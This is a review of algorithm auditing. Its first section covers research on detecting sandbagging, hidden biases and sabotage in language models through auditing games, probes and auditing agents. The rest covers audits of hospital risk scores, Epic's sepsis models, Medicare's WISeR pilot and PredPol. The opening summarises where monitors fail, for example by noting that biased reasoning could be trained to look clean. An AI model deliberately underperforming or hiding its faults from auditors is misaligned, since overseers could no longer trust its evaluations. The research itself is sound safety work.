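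*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed part of their ability, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Black-box methods, which rely on querying the model, failed. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, were more promising but still unreliable. Retraining the models to bring out hidden ability also raised false alarms about models that were not sandbagging.

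The difference from AuditBench probably comes from the type of fault. Flattery and political bias appear in a model's answers if the auditor finds the right prompt, but a model that withholds an ability gives the same answers as one that lacks it. Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest for withheld abilities, though the game also shows that the available white-box methods are not yet reliable.

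White-box tools gave mixed results in a test on medical bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers and then questioned the model, with or without white-box tools. A judge scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. Across 163 models, the agent scored highest on the racial bias and lowest on the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21.

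Wang and colleagues found that audits relying on queries alone were more successful when a model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age more often (a correlation of 0.79). They had trained the models only on the final answers. A developer could remove this clue by also training the reasoning to look unbiased.

### Auditing risk scores through queries alone

Most games use chatbots, whose possible inputs are endless. A hospital risk score uses perhaps 20 or 30 variables, so an auditor with black-box access can explore it much more thoroughly. Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that seeing the weights adds little in this setting.

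Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks on invented patients with bleeding around the brain. One network's training data under-recorded the deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying relatives home. The network underestimated these women's risk by an amount that would turn a true risk of 50 per cent into an estimate of 17 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with a tool for running calculations, looked for groups with suspicious predictions. It found the women in all three runs with access to the network's weights and in all three with access only to its predictions. On a comparison network without the bias, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, and it had the weights in that run.

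A simple program that tried combinations of patient characteristics found the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Its designers knew roughly what to look for, an advantage Astra lacked. Repairing the network was harder than finding the bias and, unlike finding it, required the weights. Astra raised the women's scores by nearly the right amount but also changed everyone else's slightly. A short program did the repair slightly better.

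For the second experiment, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used real patient records from a large international stroke trial to build eight models, including logistic regressions, tree-based models and neural networks. They then made 24 flawed copies. In some, the predicted risk was too low for a group such as older patients with a particular symptom. In others, a factor that raises actual risk lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age or blood pressure. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to their predictions.

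It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor. A program written for the task found all 24 flaws. These results are strong evidence that an auditor can find large faults of a known kind without the vendor's weights, and they support O'Neil's side of the dispute for risk scores.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Astra reported 1,089 problems that the researchers could check, and 60 per cent of these failed a test set in advance. Most of those that failed described real features of the model that were too small to pass, such as tiny steps in the tree-based models. About 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. On flawed models, Astra nearly always put the planted flaw at the top of its list. But it also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw,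 and these lists were longer on average. A hospital that received only such a list could not tell whether its model had a flaw like the planted ones, though it could check each item with further queries.

Both experiments cover faults that are visible in the predictions. If a model underestimated every patient's risk by the same amount, its outputs would look normal, and an auditor would need outcome data to discover the error. The instructions for the stroke models also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment does not show how well Astra would detect other kinds.

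### People who see the formula

An auditor may spend weeks on a model, but a nurse or a judge usually sees one prediction at a time and has to decide whether to trust it. Supporters of readable models hope that seeing how the model works will help these users notice errors.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two inputs for some people and eight for others, and in each case its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

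People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so the formula helped them understand it. They did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though the model was generally more accurate than they were. The last two flats were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors than people who could not.

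The later experiments suggest that information overload was the reason. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When the researchers added a note saying that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Participants had apparently been studying the numbers in the formula and overlooking the unusual flat.

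Rudin argues for readable models so that experts can inspect them before anyone uses them. This result does not refute that argument, because the participants were members of the public pricing a dozen flats. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that a visible formula will protect people from a model's errors in everyday use. A warning that a case is unlike the ones the model learned from may protect them better, and a program can give such a warning for an opaque model too.

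### Clinicians who see a biased model

Doctors know much more about patients than the public knows about flats, so they might make better use of an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians saw nine cases, starting with two without AI input to measure their unaided accuracy. Six others came with a model's predictions. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a random half of the clinicians also saw explanations of those predictions, which were highlighted areas on the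 patient's X-ray.

Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to give too much weight to a patient's age. The explanations made this bias visible. For patients over 80, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is unrelated to why a patient cannot breathe.

| What clinicians saw | Effect on their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model with explanations | Rose by 4.4 percentage points |
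| Biased model without explanations | Fell seriously |
| Biased model with explanations | Fell seriously; the explanations did not make up the loss |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* stresses that the clinicians were shown evidence of the fault. The result fits Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's warning about heat maps. The trial used written cases, so it doesn't measure how doctors perform at the bedside, where they can examine the patient and order more tests. It shows that telling clinicians which parts of an image a model relied on is a poor safeguard against a biased model.

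Explanations may add little even when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the gain came from the prediction. The further 0.8-point gain with the map could easily be due to chance, though the study had too few surgeons to rule out a small benefit.

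These participants all judged individual cases, so the trials do not test whether explanations help auditors find a mistake that a model repeats across many images, which is the kind DeGrave and colleagues found.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Auditing games rest on the assumption that planted faults resemble accidental ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested part of this assumption by training each of several behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes, into small language models in seven different ways. They adjusted the training so that the models displayed each behaviour about equally often. The same behaviour was still far easier to detect with white-box tools in some models than in others, and no training method consistently made detection easiest. Behaviours mixed into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how accidental faults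 arise, were often among the hardest to detect.

Success rates for white-box tools depend partly on how the organisers planted the fault. Short, narrow training can leave unusual traces in a model's activations that have little to do with the current prompt. A tool that detects those traces may do well in an experiment but find nothing in an ordinary chatbot.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that nobody had planted. They ran language models on real users' prompts, picked out surprising answers and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a short piece of code contained a function with inputs named "max" and "min", and Google's Gemma model got the function's range of results wrong 26 times out of 30. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30.

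They then asked other AI models to predict whether such edits would change an answer. Some had only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. None of the tools improved the predictions, although similar tools had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other.

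This is one of the more important results for auditors because it concerns the kind of fault they will meet. However, the experiment favoured querying, since Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain, and anyone with black-box access can make that edit and see what happens. White-box tools are most needed where editing the prompt cannot give the answer, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. The experiment did not cover such cases, though the tools' failure on easier ones is a bad sign.

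Players in most games also know that there is something to find. In AuditBench, every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was not penalised for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. A real auditor has to be able to conclude that a model is sound. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a model that had no planted fault but was told not to deny having a goal. The auditor rarely concluded that the model had no such goal.

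*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome at Anthropic, where a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and two harmless models are too few to measure a false alarm rate.

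The stroke models show how much that rate matters. Suppose one risk score in ten had a flaw as large as the planted ones. An auditor that found 96 per cent of these flawed scores, but also listed problems for 21 of every 24 sound ones, would report about 88 per cent of the scores it examined. Only about 11 per cent of the reported scores would have such a flaw.

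## Audits of health care algorithms using patient and government records

The software a hospital buys doesn't come with a set of known correct outputs to check it against, but auditors can often use data on patient outcomes instead. Several of the best-known audits in health care did this without using the models' weights. Outsiders without patient records have had to use other methods. In one case they used public-records law and learned much more about the companies involved than about their models.

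### A score that measured spending instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses more help, such as a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, audited one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

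The researchers had the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance claims the software used as inputs, and the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and medical costs. They knew what the developer had trained the software to predict.

The researchers sorted the patients by score, then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure, among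 other problems.

The problem arose because the software predicted a patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, and the hospital treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty can make it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients distrust doctors or get less treatment from them.

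Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would each receive $8,000 of care a year, so software that predicts costs perfectly would give them the same score.

The researchers simulated a selection based on health to estimate how many places would go to different patients. They compared the healthiest White patient above the cut-off with the sickest Black patient below it, gave the place to the Black patient if that patient was sicker, and repeated this until no more swaps were possible. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

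Better software would probably not achieve that figure, though it is often quoted as if it would. The simulation used information about illnesses that no software could have had in advance, and it gave no places to sick White patients below the cut-off. The researchers also trained their own models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the model predicted total costs and nearly double that, 26.7 per cent, when it predicted chronic illnesses.

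The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured people across the country and found the same bias, which suggests that the problem was not specific to one hospital. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted illness with predicted cost. With the new score, the gap in illness between Black and white patients with equal scores shrank by 84 per cent.

### Why queries would have missed it

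The obvious test for an auditor with black-box access would have been to send the software two records that differed only in the patient's race. The scores would have been the same, because the software did not use race as an input. The auditor could also have compared the predictions with patients' later costs. That test would not have shown any sign of bias either, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs.

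The weights would not have helped much either, since they relate past claims to future spending and contain no information about how sick a person with a given bill is. The most useful fact about the software's design was that it predicted costs, and this could have been disclosed in a sentence of documentation. Someone who knew this, and knew that Black Americans often receive less care, could have suspected the problem, but confirming and measuring it required health records.

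The fault lay in using the score to find the patients who most needed help. An insurer that wants to cut spending might reasonably select the patients it expects to be expensive. The developer could fairly say that the software did what it was built to do, so an auditor who accepted the developer's own standard would have passed the software.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis prediction model, based on data from three sites. A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Among the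 2,552 stays with sepsis, it flagged only 183 in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, which are the cases where an alert is most likely to be useful.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published outside tests of this and other Epic models.

| What the Epic model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in outside tests | Outside studies |
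|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Outside studies found results close to Epic's figure for the deterioration model, so a developer's own tests do not always overstate performance. Some of the other gaps between Epic's figures and outside results are partly due to which patients the outside studies included. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure.

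The sepsis result also rests on a large but not very varied set of patients. One study of nine hospitals supplied 87 per cent of the 922,754 patients, and the other two studies both came from Michigan. AUROC at those nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues calculate that 99.7 per cent of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. The average of 0.65 is therefore good evidence against Epic's advertised range, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model would do at a particular hospital.

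Part of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic did not develop version 1 using Sepsis-3, the definition based on signs of infection and organ failure that most later studies adopted. The researchers tested the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, and the results depended heavily on what they counted as a correct alert. Sensitivity was 14.7 per cent and PPV was 7.6 per cent when sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, but the same alerts scored 41.5 per cent and 31.4 per cent when sepsis at any time during the visit counted.

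The second pair of figures makes the model look better than it was, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were also live during the study, which could have made the model seem more accurate. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood test, and those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis.

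### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes. At each system, the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
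| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Specificity is the share of people without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged, so Michigan's 83 per cent means a false positive rate of 17 per cent. A hospital can work out PPV from three of these numbers:

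PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

For Michigan, the positive predictive value (PPV) is (0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) = 0.0246 / 0.1876, or about 13 per cent. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis is rarest there.

The thresholds may be the most practical finding. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many of the cases it caught at 14, while Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold. A hospital cannot get the right threshold from a brochure or another hospital's study, and the model's weights alone would not be enough to determine it.

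The 60 per cent sensitivity figure also excludes some sepsis patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are erratic. The researchers followed this advice and excluded people who met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60 to about 42 per cent. Many of them were probably so obviously ill that no alert was needed, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60 per cent of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

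The researchers also checked whether version 2's scores only reflected what doctors already suspected, as version 1's may have. They discarded every score produced after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. This is good evidence that version 2 adds information, but it does not show that the model improves survival.

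### One alert or one patient

These results come from evaluating the model once per visit, but nurses see individual alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the two approaches on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals around Boston. When evaluated once per stay, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

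Judging the model by hospital stay makes it look better, partly because patients without sepsis went home sooner. Half of them left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm, while half of the patients with sepsis stayed for nearly a week or longer. For patients with sepsis, this method also leaves out false alarms raised more than eight hours before the sepsis began.

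Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they judged individual scores. The model's AUROCs for sepsis within four hours were 0.75 to 0.86, but staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. Unlike Tufts, the four health systems they studied had tuned the model on their own past patients, which may explain some of the difference.

The two studies also differ on how to handle so many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. At Tufts, AUROC fell to 0.53 in a simulation that silenced alerts for eight hours, because an early false alarm could suppress a later alert that came just before sepsis. Before choosing a silencing rule, a hospital could use its own records to check how often this would happen.

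The model's performance at Tufts varied widely by age. It flagged 32 per cent of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and caught only 35 per cent of cases in patients under 34, though there were just 54 such cases. Results were similar across racial groups, but only 77 stays by Black patients involved sepsis, which is enough to rule out a very large racial gap in sensitivity but not a moderate one.

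### What hospitals could test, and what Epic changed

The researchers in these studies needed stored scores and records of what happened next, not the model's weights or its responses to invented patients. A hospital can also collect scores in silent mode, where the software runs but staff do not see its alerts. Tufts did this with version 2, which avoids the problem in Houston of alerts influencing the outcome. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions by running version 1 silently while version 2 produced the alerts.

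Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and threshold. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7 to 14 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from local tuning, which Epic added in version 2. Epic's own AUROCs for version 2, between 0.83 and 0.86, were also much closer to outsiders' results than its figures for version 1 had been.

Outside criticism probably contributed to the change. Epic released version 2 the year after the Michigan study, and Wong and colleagues say that the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method. The Tufts researchers add that Epic developed it with the same definition of sepsis that they used to test it. Epic may have planned some of the changes anyway, so the timing is only suggestive. The criticism also had limited effect, since many organisations kept using version 1.

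Patient records show that a threshold of 14 at Michigan is equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, but not which of the model's 66 inputs behave differently in the two places. An engineer would need the model as well as the records to find that out. Outsiders cannot run tests on patient records unless they work with an Epic customer, and many customers do not run them either. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

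### WISeR and the lawsuit over its records

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring advance approval. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee procedures, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A private company in each state uses AI to help assess doctors' requests for approval. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

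The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS in January for its contracts with the companies, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits of the programme. CMS missed the legal deadlines and EFF sued in March. The suit seeks information and does not try to stop the pilot (Crowell & Moring, *WISeR Under Scrutiny*). In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages obtained through the suit, and in October it published over 800 more (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

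The records contain a good deal about delays. The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but EFF found a status report that mentions one left unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies within three months of the launch.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Complaint from CMS |
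|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline |
| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | 17 March | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions |

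Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, as Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports.

The number of denials is less certain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months and says that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) uses the same release and also describes two companies over three months, but gives a total of 5,944. Both totals cannot be right if they count the same thing. Neither would be evidence of error by itself, because CMS chose these services on the grounds that doctors often provide them unnecessarily,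 so some of the denials may have been correct.

The contracts give the companies a reason to deny too much. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20 per cent according to Terzo, which would be as much as $1,000 on a $5,000 treatment. The penalty for poor speed and accuracy is weak. EFF found that it reduces payments by 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave at least $900 of the $1,000. A company loses the whole payment if the patient wins an appeal, but that may not be much of a check either. Terzo cites figures for private Medicare plans in 2024, when patients won about four in five appeals but nine in ten denials were never appealed.

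### What a clinician's approval shows

CMS says the software does not make the final decision to deny. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes CMS's statement that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation against payment. CMS made that statement before EFF published the October records, so it is not a response to them. If CMS enforces the rule, no patient loses coverage solely because of the software's output.

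The rule does not settle how much the software influences the result. CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* says that the clinicians work for the companies, which earn money from denials. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a biased model misled clinicians. They were diagnosing patients, not reviewing payment requests, but the finding is a reason to check whether reviewers ever depart from the software's advice. EFF also asks whether reviewers have enough time and authority to do so. A log showing that a clinician approved every denial would prove that CMS's rule was followed, but to judge whether the review was independent, an auditor would need to know how often clinicians overruled the software and how long they spent on each case.

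EFF says that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies used to train them, and that it is unclear whether WISeR has safeguards against bias. Outsiders can use public-records law to get documents that the government holds, but these may not include a contractor's technical files. EFF has obtained outside-the-box access but lacks even black-box access, because it cannot submit a test request to see what the software recommends.

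Existing records are hard to connect to the algorithms. A broken portal may cause a late letter, and a wrong denial may come from the software, the reviewer or the coverage rules. Approvals are ambiguous too. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did, auditors can't use Ohio's early approvals to assess how well any AI judged the requests.

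Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited, and 16 hospitals in Washington said approvals were taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. These accounts are good evidence of harmful delays, although they come from people who want the programme changed and do not show how many denials were wrong.

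Medicare is well placed to examine denials because it pays for much of its patients' later care and could look for treatment that followed a denial. It could also ask doctors with no financial interest to review a random sample of decisions. A letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) in June asks CMS for more basic figures, including the shares of requests that the companies approve, deny and dismiss in each state, and how often patients appeal. Even those figures would combine the effects of the software and its reviewers, and separating them would require both the software's recommendation and the clinician's decision in each case.

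## Audits of policing and court algorithms

Auditors of hospital software can compare a score with a patient's later health, but auditors of policing software usually have to check its output against crime reports and arrests, which depend partly on where police go and whom they stop. Access to the software is also difficult to get. Outsiders have relied on a published formula, an unprotected server and public-records requests, while official bodies have had the cooperation of police departments.

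### A published algorithm and Oakland's drug arrests

PredPol was one of the largest American sellers of software that forecasts where crime will happen. Its algorithm, based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Each day it marks squares on a map for officers to patrol. The company argued that software with no information about race could not violate anyone's civil rights. Unusually, PredPol published the algorithm in a journal, so Lum and Isaac could run it for *To predict and serve?* (2016) without the company's permission.

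One study used records of drug crime from Oakland, California. To estimate how much drug use the police had missed, it combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly poor, non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

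Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records and noted which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. The algorithm could produce this disparity without data on anyone's race because the locations of past arrests carried the same information.

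Such predictions can also create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but police have recorded 12 offences a month in one and 10 in the other. Software that ranks places by recorded crime sends the patrol to the first district. If the extra officers find 20 per cent more offences there, the monthly counts become 14.4 and 10. The wider gap keeps the first district at the top of the ranking, so the second never gets the patrol that might have corrected the record.

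Lum and Isaac simulated how a policing algorithm affects its own data. They added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, then fed the result back in. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

No Oakland officer acted on these predictions, and the 20 per cent was an assumption, so the study shows how a loop could arise but not that one did. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by a co-author of the study, adds that the estimates assume people commit drug offences where they live. Drug crime is also an extreme case, because police mostly discover it themselves. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so extra patrols should distort burglary records less. PredPol says it advises clients not to predict drug crime, though journalists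 later found four places that predicted it.

### Predictions on an open server

Journalists from The Markup and Gizmodo obtained PredPol's crime predictions because the company had left them on a server that required no password. A page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website linked to the server, which held predictions for dozens of departments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) covers 5.9 million predictions that the company sent to 38 American agencies over nearly three years.

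The journalists counted the predictions in each census block group, an area with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, according to a companion article on their method (The Markup, 2021). In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in block groups with no predictions or fewer than the median. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and Latino residents in seven. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. Ten places did not follow the general pattern, in some cases because the predictions fell on car parks and main roads in richer districts.

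PredPol, by then called Geolitica, agreed that the reports appeared to come from its software but called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". It pointed out that the files for at least 20 departments included predictions made after their contracts had ended, but the journalists had already removed these. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, also said that some neighbourhoods received more predictions because their residents reported more crime.

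Spreading patrols evenly could leave people in high-crime neighbourhoods with less protection. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the predictions match later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the adjustment because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

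But reports are an uneven measure of crime. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, victims reported 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violence were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and richer people reported crime less often than poorer people. Two neighbourhoods with equal crime could therefore have different numbers of reports, so an algorithm that matched the reports more closely would not necessarily be better at finding crime.

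The journalists also could not establish what the predictions led officers to do. They filed more than 100 records requests, and most agencies refused to provide any data. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. The investigation is strong evidence that PredPol's recommendations fell unequally on different groups, but not that they changed how police treated anyone.

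### A city that ignored its predictions

The software's accuracy was also difficult to measure. PredPol said that patrols deter crime, so when a predicted crime did not occur, the prediction might have been wrong or police might have prevented the crime. To tell which, an auditor needs to know where officers went. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave the journalists more than a few days of such records. Its police said they had hardly used the software, so Plainfield had in effect run it in silent mode, as some hospitals do with sepsis models.

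The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the test. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a square about 500 feet across and a police shift of 11 to 12 hours. The journalists counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of that type during the shift, within a slightly larger square. They left out the 129 predictions whose locations a patrol had visited, but the published total in the burglary row below includes a few of them.

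| Crime predicted, February to December 2018 | Predictions | Share that matched a reported crime | Reported crimes that a prediction matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All types predicted | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) emphasises the software's overall hit rate, or positive predictive value (PPV), which was under half a per cent. That rate was almost certain to be very low, because with 336 crimes and 23,631 predictions it would have been only 1.4 per cent even if every crime had matched one prediction. Sensitivity is more informative here. It was 10 per cent, so nine in ten crimes of the predicted types happened outside the predicted times and places.

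The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random. It would be more useful to compare it with a list of the streets that had the most crime the year before. In Seattle, half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks, so such a list might do fairly well. Elgin's police chief wrote that officers there thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

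Plainfield is one small city, and Geolitica had warned Elgin that its software might not work well where there was little crime. Geolitica did not respond to the findings. Its website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location, but with 80 predictions a day, a few crimes would happen that close to one by chance. The company was about to close when the results came out. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the code that predicted crime.

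### Chicago's list of people

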